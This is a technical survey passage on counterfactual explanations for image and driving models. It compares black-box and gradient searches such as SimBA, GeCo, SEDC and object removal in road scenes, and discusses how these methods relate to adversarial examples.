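A decision model usually returns a probability along with its decision. If a change to a road image raises the probability of "move forward" from 0.02 to 0.03, the output is still "stop", but the search has moved closer to a flip. Guided searches use this information, which random search ignores, and they can flip a decision on a large image with a realistic number of queries. But the flips they find in pixel space are mostly adversarial perturbations.

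### Hill climbing

Hill climbing makes a small random change, keeps it if the score improves, and continues from the improved version. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, call their version SimBA. Applied to a road image, it works as follows:

1. Query the model on the query image and note the probability of the target decision.
2. Pick at random one colour value of one pixel that the search has not yet tried.
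3. Raise this value by a fixed step ε and query the model. If the probability of the target decision rises, keep the change.
4. If it does not rise, lower the value by ε instead and query again. Keep this change if it helps, and otherwise restore the original value.
5. Return to step 2 until the decision flips or the budget runs out.

The flat decision boundary from the previous section shows how much this helps. Let *u* again be the direction of the shortest path to the boundary, of length *r*. Changing the *i*-th colour value by ε in the better direction brings the image closer to the boundary by ε|*uᵢ*|. If the model's weights follow a normal distribution, |*uᵢ*| averages 0.8/√*d*. After *T* kept changes, the image has moved about 0.8ε*T*/√*d* towards the boundary. Its distance from the query image is only ε√*T*, because each change is at right angles to all the others. The decision flips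 when the progress equals *r*, at a distance of

$$L \approx 1.25\, r\sqrt{\frac{d}{T}}$$

On a flat boundary, the first direction is right half the time, so each kept change takes 1.5 queries on average. Guo and colleagues measured 1.4 to 1.5 on real networks. For a road image with 393,216 colour values, this gives:

| Values changed | Queries | Distance at the flip | Change per changed value, for *r* = 0.5 (in levels out of 255) |
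|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,500 | 25*r* | 100 |
| 10,000 | 15,000 | 7.9*r* | 10 |
| 100,000 | 150,000 | 2.5*r* | 1 |
| 393,216 | 590,000 | 1.25*r* | 0.25 |

Random steps of length 10*r* would need more than 10⁸⁵⁰ queries to flip the same decision. Hill climbing flips it at a distance of less than 10*r* with 15,000 queries, because each change it keeps builds on the earlier ones.

Guo and colleagues tested SimBA on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, with a ResNet-50 network as the classifier. SimBA flipped 98.6% of the labels, after 1,665 queries on average. Half of the searches needed no more than 944. Any of the 999 wrong labels counted as a flip. When the search had to reach one randomly chosen label, the average rose to 7,899 queries.

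A second version adds or subtracts smooth wave patterns across the whole image instead of changing single colour values. Either adding or subtracting a wave pattern improved the score 98% of the time, compared with 73% for single values. This version needed only 1,283 queries on average but flipped slightly fewer labels (97.8%), apparently because some images have no nearby flip made of smooth waves. Guo and colleagues also tried three network designs, and DenseNet-121 was the easiest to flip. The standard road-scene test uses the same design, although here it classified everyday photographs.

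### Gradient estimation from pairs of queries

Hill climbing tests one direction at a time and never revises a change it has kept. Gradient estimation instead combines many tests into an approximate gradient and then moves all the colour values together:

1. Draw a noise pattern *z*, with an independent random number for every colour value.
2. Query the model on the image with a little of this noise added, and again with the same noise subtracted.
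3. Multiply the pattern by the difference between the two scores.
4. Average the results over *n* patterns, move the image a short way in that direction, and start again from the new image.

If *f* is the score, *σ* the strength of the noise, and each random number has mean 0 and variance 1, the estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{f(x+\sigma z_i)-f(x-\sigma z_i)}{2\sigma}\;z_i$$

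When the noise is weak, the fraction is close to *g·zᵢ*, the part of the true gradient *g* that lies along the pattern. Patterns that raise the score therefore get a positive weight in the average, and patterns that lower it get a negative one. The parts unrelated to the gradient tend to cancel out. Using pairs removes the score of the unchanged image, which would otherwise add a large random error to every term.

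The cancellation is slow in high dimensions. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+d}}$$

With 2,500 pairs on a road image, the cosine is only 0.08. A step in the estimated direction reaches a flat boundary at about 13*r*, while hill climbing with the same 5,000 queries reaches it at about 14*r*. A cosine of 0.9 takes 1.7 million pairs, or 3.4 million queries. Changing each colour value separately and recording the effect takes only 393,217 queries and gives an almost exact gradient.

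In the ImageNet test by Guo and colleagues, hill climbing did clearly better than the QL-attack, which estimates gradients from queries. The QL-attack needed 28,174 queries on average and flipped 85.4% of the labels.

Cai and Wunder (2024), in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, used estimated gradients instead to mark the pixels that matter most to a decision. They used 5,000 queries per image. To compare methods, they deleted pixels in order of estimated importance and measured how far the model's confidence fell, where a larger fall meant a higher score. On 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, their method scored 0.947 and a method with access to the true gradients scored 0.943. On photographs of 299 by 299 pixels, their method scored lower, at 0.795 against 0.881, though more queries narrowed the gap.

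### Genetic search

A genetic search works on a population of candidates. It changes them at random (mutation), combines pairs (crossover) and keeps the best (selection). Crossover can join two partial successes. In the rent example, candidate 3 allowed pets and had a laminate floor, for a predicted rent of 955 euros, and candidate 5 had better windows and parquet, for 995. Neither reached 1,000, but combining the pets and laminate of candidate 3 with the windows of candidate 5 gives 1,015. A mutation that puts the carpet back then gives 1,005 with only two changes, which is the closest example.

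Schleich, Geng and colleagues (2021), in *GeCo*, describe a genetic search for tables of data that tries small changes first. An analyst can add rules, for instance that age may only increase, and can group related features so that they change together. With its default settings, GeCo proceeds as follows:

1. Make 20 copies of the original for each feature or group, and change only that feature or group in each copy.
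2. Query the model on every candidate and keep the 100 with the best scores.
3. Mutate each survivor by changing one more feature, with five new values for each feature it has not yet changed.
4. For every two sets of changed features in the population, cross the best candidate with one set and the best candidate with the other.
5. Select the best 100 from the old and new candidates together.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the top five all flip the decision and no new candidate enters the top five.

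The score, where lower is better, depends on the probability *M(x′)* of the desired outcome and on a distance that is at most 1:

$$\text{score}(x')=\begin{cases}\text{dist}(x,x') & \text{if } M(x')>0.5\\[2pt] \text{dist}(x,x')+1+(1-M(x')) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Every candidate that flips the decision therefore ranks above every candidate that does not. Among those that do not flip it, a higher probability improves the rank, so the search uses near misses.

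CERTIFAI, an earlier genetic search, works in the opposite direction. According to Schleich and colleagues, it starts with a population of candidates that all have the desired outcome, then reduces their distance to the original. The result depends heavily on where those first candidates come from.

In *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*, Virgolin and Fracaros present a third variant, CoGS. It starts with 1,000 mostly random candidates and runs for 100 generations. Crossover swaps feature values between two random parents. Mutation changes each feature with probability 1/*d* and moves a numerical feature by at most an eighth of its range. CoGS selects survivors by repeatedly drawing two candidates and keeping the better one.

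Unlike GeCo, CoGS scores candidates only on their distance from the original, the number of changed features and whether the decision flipped, so it works on models that return no probabilities. But until a candidate flips the decision, the score favours those nearest the original, which doesn't help locate the decision boundary. On a small table, 1,000 random candidates usually include some flips, but on a road image they might include none, or only heavily noisy images.

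### Comparisons on tables of data

Virgolin and Fracaros compared CoGS with four other black-box searches on five datasets with 10 to 20 features. DiCE stands here for the library's genetic algorithm, not its random sampler. LORE generates candidates around the input, fits a small decision tree to them and reads off rules for changing the decision. Nelder-Mead, a classic method from numerical optimisation, moves a small cluster of points step by step towards better scores. With a random forest as the decision model, the flip rates were:

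| Search | Credit risk | Income | House price | Productivity | Recidivism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoGS | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DiCE (genetic) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Growing Spheres | 46% | 89% | 100% | 86% | 30% |
| LORE | 56% | 20% | 68% | 24% | 60% |
| Nelder-Mead | 8% | 5% | 4% | 3% | 14% |

With a neural network, CoGS and DiCE again flipped every decision. Growing Spheres flipped 25% to 100% of decisions, LORE 28% to 84%, and Nelder-Mead 9% to 51%. DiCE's examples were usually farther from the original than CoGS's. When Nelder-Mead succeeded, its examples were about as close as CoGS's, which suggests that it searches well only close to the original.

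The comparison did not test all five methods under equal conditions. Growing Spheres and Nelder-Mead handle only numerical features, so Virgolin and Fracaros had to code categories as whole numbers. Growing Spheres reached 100% on the one dataset with a single categorical feature. LORE was so slow that they gave it a smaller budget and tested it on fewer inputs.

Schleich and colleagues compared GeCo with SimCF, a hill-climbing method they adapted from SimBA. SimCF picks a random feature, tries five permitted values, keeps the best one, and repeats until the decision flips. They ran both methods on 5,000 people from two datasets, with a single decision tree as the model. GeCo always found an example, while SimCF failed for 2.4% of people in the credit dataset and 1.5% in the income dataset. In the credit dataset, GeCo changed 1.27 features on average and SimCF changed 2.98. Both were fast,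 and GeCo took less than 0.3 seconds per person.

For one 49-year-old woman in the income dataset, GeCo raised capital gains from zero to $4,787 and changed nothing else. SimCF raised them to $7,688 and added a capital loss of $1,380. Hill climbing can easily pick up such extra changes because it keeps any change that helps at the time, even if later changes make it unnecessary. A single decision tree is also difficult for hill climbing because the tree's output stays constant over large regions, so many small steps don't change the score.

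Schleich and colleagues also wrote their own version of CERTIFAI, whose code was not public, and drew its first candidates from the dataset. This version took 5.6 times as long as GeCo and produced counterfactual examples farther from the original input.

These tests are all low-dimensional, and their results do not carry over to pixels. The credit and income datasets have 14 and 12 variables, respectively. If GeCo treated every colour value of a road image as a feature, its first population would take 7.9 million queries, and the first round of mutation would take nearly 200 million.

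### Gradient descent

A white-box search does not have to estimate the gradient. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed the procedure that many later gradient-based searches build on. For a model *f*, an input *x* and a target output *y′*, they solve

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2+d(x,x')$$

Here λ weights the prediction error. In Jacob and colleagues' objective, it weights the distance, so raising λ has the opposite effect. Altmeyer, van Deursen and Liem (2023), in *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals*, also weight the distance by λ and use this form as the baseline in their software library.

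In practice, the search runs like this:

1. Start from random values for *x′* and a small λ.
2. Compute the gradient of the whole expression with respect to *x′*, take a small step that lowers the expression, and repeat until it stops falling.
3. If the output is not close enough to the target, raise λ and continue.
4. Run the search again from other random starting points and keep the best result.

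Repeated starts help because gradient descent can get stuck at a point better than those nearby but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues suggest showing users several of these results as alternative explanations. For step 2 they used Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks, but found that any optimiser able to train the model worked about equally well.

A linear model shows what raising λ does. Let *w* be its weights and *m* the gap between the current and the target output. If *d* is the squared straight-line distance, the best change is

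$$\delta=\frac{\lambda\,m}{1+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

This change follows the shortest path to the boundary and closes a fraction λ‖*w*‖²/(1 + λ‖*w*‖²) of the gap. That fraction is 50% when λ‖*w*‖² is 1, 90% when it is 9, and 99% when it is 99. The output approaches the target but never reaches it, so the procedure needs a rule for "close enough".

The gradient makes this practical for images. Without it, measuring how each of the 393,216 colour values affects the output takes one query per value, plus one for the unchanged image. At 1,000 queries a second, a single step takes six and a half minutes, and 100 steps take about 11 hours.

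A gradient pass gives the same information with a few times the computation of one query. After the normal forward run, it works backwards from the output and computes how strongly the output depends on each value in the last layer. It uses those results to do the same for the layer before, and so on back to the pixels. A unit change in a value in the middle of the network usually has the same effect on the output, whichever pixel caused it. The backward run therefore computes this effect once and reuses it for every pixel, whereas separate probes would repeat the work hundreds of thousands of times. At the same speed, one hundred gradient passes take well under a second.

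### Why the flips explain so little

A better pixel search gets closer to the smallest change that flips the model's decision, and on images that change is usually invisible. In the earlier example with *r* = 0.5, it alters each colour value by a fifth of a brightness step. The photographs that Guo and colleagues show before and after SimBA look identical. Someone who wants to know why the road model answered "stop" would receive two images of the street that look the same but have different decisions.

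Wachter and colleagues saw this problem in 2017. Their examples used tabular data, and they wrote that researchers would need a better way to characterise natural images before such explanations could be reliable for images. They also pointed out that DeepFool, an algorithm for finding adversarial perturbations, searches for the smallest change that flips a decision, and they called its result "a counterfactual by a different name".

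In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) prove that Wachter's method gives the same result as DeepFool for certain settings, where a linear model approximates the classifier well. The formula above shows why. As λ grows, the change approaches *m w*/‖*w*‖², which is DeepFool's step if both methods aim for the boundary. They prove a similar result for the Carlini-Wagner attack. For other settings, they derive limits on how much the results can differ, and these limits shrink as the input gets closer to the boundary. Their experiments used tabular data. The proofs concern the algorithms and do not settle whether counterfactual and adversarial examples mean the same thing.

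### Are they the same thing?

Wachter and colleagues thought that adversarial methods still differed from counterfactual ones because they use unsuitable distance measures, which spread tiny changes over many values, and produce images slightly outside the space of real images.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both points. A sparse distance does not solve the problem, because other researchers had found that changing one pixel is often enough to make a network misclassify an image, and that change explains nothing even though it is sparse and visible. Such images can also occur in the real world, since some perturbations still work after someone prints the image and photographs the print. Browne and Swift conclude that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally the same and differ only in what the inputs mean. "Your income was too low"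 is an explanation because income means something to the applicant, which is not true of the redness of one pixel. For the same reason, they say, pixel values cannot explain driving instructions. They propose finding meaningful quantities inside the network, such as a unit that responds to hubcaps, and stating the explanation in terms of those.

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that counterfactual and adversarial examples have different definitions. A counterfactual example is the closest input that gets a different decision, whether that decision is right or wrong. An adversarial example must be misclassified, but it only has to be close enough to the original input. Freiesleben's main argument uses an imaginary classifier that is always right. This classifier has counterfactual examples, such as a 9 that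 closely resembles a given 3, but it has no adversarial examples because it never misclassifies an input.

Freiesleben also explains why image searches so often end in misclassification. Training images of different classes lie far apart, and the space between them contains vast numbers of inputs unlike anything the model has seen, so the closest input with a different label is likely to be one on which the model is unreliable. In response to Browne and Swift, Freiesleben notes that people have built imperceptible attacks on tabular data with meaningful features, and that some methods produce meaningful counterfactual images. The meaning of the inputs therefore cannot be the defining difference between counterfactuals and attacks.

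Misclassification is a poor test of whether an example helps someone inspect a driving model, although Freiesleben's argument works as a matter of definition. Suppose a search removes a billboard and the model switches from "stop" to "move forward" while the traffic light is still red. The new decision is wrong, so the image counts as adversarial if it is close enough to the original, but it is also a valuable explanation because it shows that the model relies on the billboard. Now suppose the model wrongly outputs "stop" at a green light and invisible noise corrects the decision. This image explains nothing, yet it is not adversarial by this definition because the new decision is right.

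For this purpose, a change is useful only if a person can interpret it, which is close to Browne and Swift's view. But they go too far in treating pixel changes as impossible to interpret. When a lamp turns from red to green, the pixel values change too, and people understand the change because the pixels change together. Pawelczyk and colleagues' results suggest that a better optimiser alone will not produce such changes. Producing them requires changing either the model or how the search ranks possible changes.

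### Robust classifiers

Adversarial training changes the model. For every training image, the procedure first searches for the small perturbation that harms the model most and then trains the model to give the right answer anyway. With weights *θ*, loss *L* and a limit ε on the perturbation, the training problem is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(M_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

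Suppose a faint pattern makes thousands of colour values 0.002 higher in "stop" images than in "move forward" images. An ordinary classifier can add up these differences into reliable evidence. If ε allows every value to change by 0.03, the inner search can reverse the pattern in any training image, so a model that relies on it does badly. The same perturbation cannot erase the difference in a traffic lamp that is 0.7 brighter when lit. Robust training thus pushes the model towards large, visible differences.

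Gradient descent on a robustly trained model has to make larger changes to flip the decision, and these changes often look like features of the target class. The method is simple and needs no image generator, but robust training takes far more compute than ordinary training and usually lowers accuracy on unchanged images.

A more basic objection to using adversarial training to explain an existing driving model is that it produces a new model with different weights, trained not to use some of the evidence that the deployed model may use. If the deployed model depends on the faint pattern, the robust model's counterfactual examples will not show it. They may show a green light instead and give a reassuring but false picture of the deployed model.

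One query can test whether an example found with the robust model also flips the deployed model's prediction. If it does, it is a counterfactual example for both models, though perhaps not the closest one for the deployed model. Otherwise, it explains only the robust model. This problem does not arise if the developers deploy the robust model itself. Jeanneret and colleagues' method, ACE, keeps the original classifier and filters the perturbations through a diffusion model.

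### Sparse changes in pixel space

A sparse search keeps the deployed model and concentrates the change on fewer pixels. The choice of distance controls how strongly it does this. Suppose one colour value has ten times the gradient of another, and the search wants the largest effect on a linear model for a given distance:

- With the straight-line distance (ℓ₂), it changes the first value ten times as much as the second.
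- With the ℓ₁.₅ distance, which adds up the differences raised to the power 1.5, it changes the first value a hundred times as much.
- With the sum of absolute differences (ℓ₁), it changes only the value with the largest gradient until that value reaches black or full brightness, and then moves on to the next.

The ℓ₁ distance works well for a loan application, where a single changed feature is easy to understand, but in an image it tends to produce scattered bright or dark dots. An intermediate distance such as ℓ₁.₅ spreads the change over more pixels while leaving most of the picture almost unchanged.

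None of these distances takes objects into account. The ℓ₁ distance is the same for a hundred altered values in one traffic light as for a hundred equal changes scattered across the sky, so the search makes whichever changes affect the model more. Sparse search is therefore more useful on a robust classifier, where the influential pixels more often belong to something visible, but the result then explains the robust classifier. On an ordinary classifier, sparse search can show where a few pixels have a strong effect, but it rarely shows what they would have to depict to change the decision.

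## Searching over regions, objects and scene settings

A road image has 393,216 colour values but perhaps a dozen objects that matter to a driver. A search that treats each object or region as a single part has few enough candidates to test many of them individually, and every change is large enough to see. But someone has to decide what the parts are and what the image should look like when one is missing.

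### Removing segments until the decision flips

SEDC (Search for EviDence Counterfactual) began as a method for explaining how a model classifies documents, and the parts it removed were words. *A Comparison of Instance-Level Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a model that predicts a person's gender from the films they have watched. The model classifies a user called Sam as male, but removing Die Hard, Taxi Driver and Mission Impossible from Sam's list changes the prediction.

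Vermeire and Martens (2020), in *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, applied the search to images, with segments in place of words. For an image *I* that the model *M* assigns to class *c*, they look for a set of segments *E* such that

$$M(I\setminus E)\neq c \qquad\text{and}\qquad M(I\setminus E')=c\ \text{ for every smaller set } E'\subset E$$

The second condition means that every segment in *E* is necessary. The search works as follows:

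1. Divide the image into segments with an algorithm that groups similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Remove each segment on its own and query the model. Stop if any removal flips the decision.
3. Otherwise, take the set whose removal lowered the score of the original decision the most. Add each remaining segment to it in turn, and query the model on every extended set.
4. If none of these flips the decision, repeat step 3. All sets tried so far remain available, except those the search has already extended.
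5. If the last round produced several flips, return the one that lowered the original score the most.

One test used a photograph of a chihuahua divided into 37 segments. Replacing two segments near the nose with the image's average colour changed the model's answer to "French bulldog". Finding these two segments takes at least 37 + 36 = 73 queries. Finding an explanation with five segments would take at least 175, while testing every set of up to five segments would take 510,415.

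SEDC saves these queries by building larger sets from the best small one. Ramon and colleagues explain that this always finds the smallest possible set for a linear model, but not always for a neural network. Vermeire and Martens checked the explanations for 100 photographs of cats by testing their subsets. In 96 cases every segment was necessary, and in two a smaller subset was enough. The other two, with 16 and 23 segments, had too many subsets to check within 15 seconds. This test would not detect a smaller explanation that included other segments.

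Vermeire and Martens also compared SEDC with LIME and SHAP, two methods that rank segments by importance after querying the model on randomly altered copies. SEDC took 2.8 seconds per image on a laptop, while LIME took 26 and SHAP took 35. A segment can also rank highly without being part of any small set that flips the decision. When they removed the same number of top-ranked segments as SEDC had needed to flip the decision, it flipped in only 49% of cases for LIME and 62% for SHAP.

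The result also depends on how a segment is removed. Painting it black has little effect where the image is already dark, as in many night-time road scenes. Blurring removes detail but keeps the rough shape and colour, so a blurred red light may still look like a red light. Filling the segment with the average colour hides both shape and colour, but leaves a flat patch that would not appear in a real camera image.

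SEDC can only remove things from an image. It can show that a "stop" decision depended on the red light, but it cannot turn the light green or add a pedestrian to find out whether "move forward" would change to "stop".

### Swapping in patches from a second image

Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, replace regions instead of blanking them. They choose a second image, the distractor, that the model assigns to the target class, and copy pieces of it into the query image until the model's decision changes.

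The copying takes place inside the network. The first part of the network, *f*, turns an image into a grid of cells, each with a list of features for one region. The second part, *g*, turns the grid into a decision. With query image *I* and distractor *I′*, the edited grid is

$$f(I^{*})=(1-a)\circ f(I)+a\circ P f(I')$$

Here *a* contains a 1 for every cell to replace and a 0 for every cell to keep, and *P* determines which distractor cell goes where. The symbol ∘ means cell-by-cell multiplication.

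The exhaustive version tests every possible swap of one cell, keeps the one that raises the target class's score the most, and repeats until the decision flips. A 7 by 7 grid has 49 × 49 = 2,401 possible swaps per round, but each swap requires rerunning only *g*, which limits the computation. A network that shrinks the road image by the same factor of 32 would produce a 16 by 8 grid, with 16,384 possible swaps per round.

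The continuous relaxation replaces this search with gradient descent. It spreads the edit over all cells instead of choosing one, using shares that add up to 1, and fills each cell with a weighted mixture of distractor cells. Gradient descent then adjusts the shares and mixtures together. In tests on bird photographs, the relaxation chose the same swap as the exhaustive version in 80% of cases. On average, it reached 92% of the best possible probability for the target class.

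Changing one bird species into another took an average of 7.4 swaps when the target species was chosen at random and 5.3 when it was a similar species. The exhaustive search took less than two seconds per image. But the method does not require the two cells to show the same body part, and in one example it replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs.

Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, address this with a second network, trained without labels, that produces similar features for similar body parts. They choose the swap of query cell *i* and distractor cell *j* that maximises

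$$\log g_{\text{target}} + 0.4\,\log s(i,j)$$

where *g*<sub>target</sub> is the probability of the target class after the swap and *s(i,j)* estimates how likely the cells are to show the same part. They also draw cells from several distractor images. To save time, they first discard the 90% of cell pairs that match worst.

Two matching cells can still both show background. Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore outline the animal with a segmentation model and ignore all cells outside it. They weight the remaining cells by their contribution to the original decision and try the most important ones first. Their comparison gives the average number of swaps for two networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50:

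| Search | Birds, VGG-16 | Birds, ResNet-50 | Dogs, VGG-16 | Dogs, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch swapping (2019) | 5.5 | 3.5 | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| Part matching, several distractors (2022) | 3.9 | 3.2 | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| Weighted segmentation (2025) | 3.8 | 3.0 | 5.9 | 4.2 |

The 2022 method needed fewer swaps on birds because of the extra distractor images, not part matching. When Vandenhende and colleagues tested the two changes separately with VGG-16, the extra images lowered the number of swaps from 5.5 to 3.5, while matching raised it to 6.8. Matching did make the swaps easier to understand. With both changes and the filter, the two cells showed the same body part in 35% of swaps, up from 8%. The filter mainly saved time. The extra images had raised the time per explanation from 0.8 to 10 seconds, and the filter cut it to 1.2 seconds.

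These methods suit photographs of one animal better than road scenes, which have no single object to outline. Limiting the search to objects that ought to matter, such as traffic lights and vehicles, would also defeat its purpose, because the search could then never reveal that a driving model relies on a billboard. The methods flip the decision by changing the feature grid, so there is no changed photograph to inspect. Goyal and colleagues paste the patches together as an illustration, but the model would have to be queried again to check whether the pasted picture also flips the decision.

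### Removing one object at a time from a road scene

Li, Chan and Chen (2020), in *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, trained a driving model to answer "go" or "stop" from three video frames that cover about a second. For each "stop", they then looked for the vehicle or pedestrian responsible:

1. Detect all vehicles and pedestrians and track them through the frames.
2. Mask one of them in every frame and delete it from the list of objects that the model receives.
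3. Run the model again and record the score for "go".
4. Put the object back and repeat with the next one.
5. Return the object whose removal gave the highest "go" score.

A scene with *n* objects takes *n* queries. The result is not always a counterfactual example, because even the highest "go" score may be too low to flip the decision.

Li and colleagues built the model to handle missing objects. Its image layers skip masked pixels and work from the surrounding ones. During training, they deleted a random object from each "go" clip that had more than one and kept the "go" label, since removing a road user should not make a driver stop. This training raised accuracy on crossing pedestrians from 18.9% to 27.0%.

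They measured accuracy by comparing the returned object with the cause that human annotators marked. The figures below are averages over ten thresholds for how closely the two boxes must overlap.

| Reason for stopping or swerving | Test frames | Object removal | Object picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing vehicle | 311 | 43.0% | 15.1% |
| Crossing pedestrian | 84 | 27.0% | 7.1% |
| Parked vehicle | 136 | 39.8% | 6.4% |
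| Congestion | 99 | 81.0% | 5.5% |

Congestion is probably the easiest case because the cause is usually a large vehicle directly ahead. The other scores are harder to interpret. A mismatch with the annotators may mean that the search failed, or that the model stopped for a different reason from the human driver. The second would be a valuable finding, but the accuracy score counts it as an error.

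### Counterfactual Vision Action Analysis

In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) applied object removal to a much larger model, Alpamayo 1. This vision-language-action model from NVIDIA predicts the path a car should take. They call their procedure Counterfactual Vision Action Analysis (CVAA) and the resulting image collection Counter-nuScenes.

The images come from nuScenes, a set of recorded drives in Boston and Singapore. Panda and colleagues selected 210 scenes and took from each the front-camera frame with the most detected objects. Each frame had between 6 and 32 of them. One network detected the objects and another traced their outlines. Google's Gemini image editor then removed each object separately and filled the gap with plausible background, producing 3,062 pairs of original and edited images.

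Alpamayo 1 generates several random paths for each image, so Panda and colleagues average them before comparing. If **p̄**ₜ is the average position at time step *t* for the original image and **p̄′**ₜ the position after the removal, the average deviation (AD) and final deviation (FD) over *T* steps are

$$\text{AD}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \bar p'_t-\bar p_t\rVert,\qquad \text{FD}=\lVert \bar p'_T-\bar p_T\rVert$$

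If a removal shifts four successive positions by 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2 metres, AD is 0.5 metres and FD is 1.2 metres. Neither measure includes a target decision, so a user who wants counterfactual examples in the strict sense would have to define one, such as a path that crosses the stop line.

| Removed object | Number | Mean AD (m) | Mean FD (m) | Scenes where it had the largest AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
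| Bus | 47 | 0.66 | 1.89 | 9 |
| Truck | 183 | 0.51 | 1.42 | 30 |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.48 | 1.40 | 41 |
| Person | 604 | 0.46 | 1.32 | 48 |
| Bicycle | 28 | 0.40 | 1.02 | 1 |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 78 |

Most removals had little effect. For three quarters of the cars, removal moved the path by less than 0.4 metres on average, though removing one car moved it by 7.8 metres. Removing traffic lights had a larger mean effect than removing cars, despite the lights' small size. Panda and colleagues could determine the colour of only 119 lights. Among these, removing a red light shifted the path by 0.76 metres on average, compared with 0.23 metres for a green one, as one would expect from a model that responds to signals.

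The high figures for buses and trucks are harder to interpret. Removing a larger object leaves a larger gap for the editor to fill, so the path may shift because of the missing object, the new background or both. The object with the largest effect in each scene covered 38,706 pixels on average, while the object with the second-largest effect covered 13,932.

The ranking of individual objects was also unstable. Panda and colleagues ran the model three times with different random seeds, and only 5.7% of objects kept the same rank. About 40% of the objects in the top three stayed there. Some rankings made little sense. In one scene, a tennis racket had the largest effect, and in another, a pedestrian who had already crossed ranked above one stepping into the car's path.

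Panda and colleagues conclude that the model responds to the scene as a whole rather than to separate objects, but random variation could explain much of their evidence. For instance, they found that 49.3% of removals brought the model's best path closer to the one the human driver took, which is about what chance would give. Running the unedited image repeatedly with different seeds would be a useful control, because it would show how much the model's output varies without any removal. Only shifts well above that level can count as effects of a removal.

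Their analysis of the model's internals also gives reason for caution. The component that generates the path amplified small differences in its input by a factor of more than 100 on average, so it could turn a slight editing flaw into a visible change of path. The test conditions were unusual as well, because the model received one still image from the front camera and blank input for all other cameras.

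### When two objects each suffice for "stop"

Panda and colleagues point out another problem with removing one object at a time. Several things in a scene can call for the same action, such as a person on the crossing and two red lights.

For example, suppose a scene has 12 objects, and only a red light and a stopped car ahead matter to the model's decision. Either one is enough for the model to choose "stop".

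| Removed | Probability of "move forward" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.02 |
| Red light | 0.03 |
| Stopped car | 0.04 |
| Any one of the other ten | 0.02 |
| Red light and stopped car | 0.91 |

Two of the 12 objects matter a great deal, but either one alone is enough to keep the decision at "stop". Removing a single object therefore never changes the decision, and a user might conclude that none of the objects matters. Li and colleagues describe the same situation when they explain why they did not train their model on "stop" clips with the cause removed. Without the car in front, the driver may still have to wait for the red light.

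The 12 objects form 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs, so testing all single objects and pairs takes 78 queries and finds the flip. SEDC's strategy would need only 23 queries, because it would remove each of the 12 objects alone, then remove the best one, the stopped car, together with each of the other 11.

This shortcut relies on the small difference between 0.04 and 0.02. Suppose removing an irrelevant parked van happened to give 0.05. SEDC would then test the 11 pairs that include the van first and find no flip. If the van and the stopped car were the best set at that point, one of the next ten queries would remove the van, the car and the light together, which flips the decision. One more query would show that the van was unnecessary, for a total of 34.

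When four objects are each a sufficient cause of the decision, the search has to remove all four. Twelve objects form 793 sets of one to four objects, and 2¹² = 4,096 subsets of any size. The decision model could process these in seconds, but each subset needs its own edited image. At five seconds per image, the 78 single objects and pairs take six and a half minutes, and all the subsets take almost six hours. The busiest Counter-nuScenes scene has 32 objects, which form 496 pairs and 4.3 billion subsets.

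*Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) proposes the reverse procedure, which starts with an empty road and adds each object on its own. In the example, the light and the car each cause "stop" on their own, so one run on the empty road and 12 runs with a single object added identify both causes.

Adding objects one at a time can miss effects that removing them reveals. For example, a driving model might decide to stop only when a pedestrian at the kerb and a zebra crossing are both present. Adding either one to an empty road wouldn't change the decision, but removing either one from the full scene would. Running both tests on 12 objects takes 25 queries, far fewer than the 4,096 needed to try every combination, although both tests can miss more complicated combinations.

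Joint causes also complicate tests of a model's stated reasons. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removes the object that a model names as its reason, runs the model again, and compares the new reason and path with the old ones. If the path doesn't change, the stated reason may still have been true, because a second sufficient cause may remain. A second cause is more likely if the model first named the red light and now names the stopped car.

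### Errors from filling the gap

An editing model that removes an object from a photograph has to invent what was behind it. According to *CrimEdit* (2025), a paper on image editing, simple fill-in models often put unwanted random objects in the gap. If the editing model replaces a stopped car with another car, the driving model's decision stays at "stop" and the search wrongly treats the original car as irrelevant. Leftover shadows and reflections cause similar problems. Some newer editing models learn from pairs of photographs taken with and without an object, so they can remove these traces too.

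An editing error can also make an object look more important than it is. In one of Li and colleagues' scenes, a group of people was crossing the road, and removing any one of them gave a high score for "go", even though the others were still in the way. The researchers suspected that masking one person also weakened the features of the people nearby. When they filled the gaps with an ordinary image editor instead, the scores fell. They tested this on a single scene, so it is unclear how often the problem occurs.

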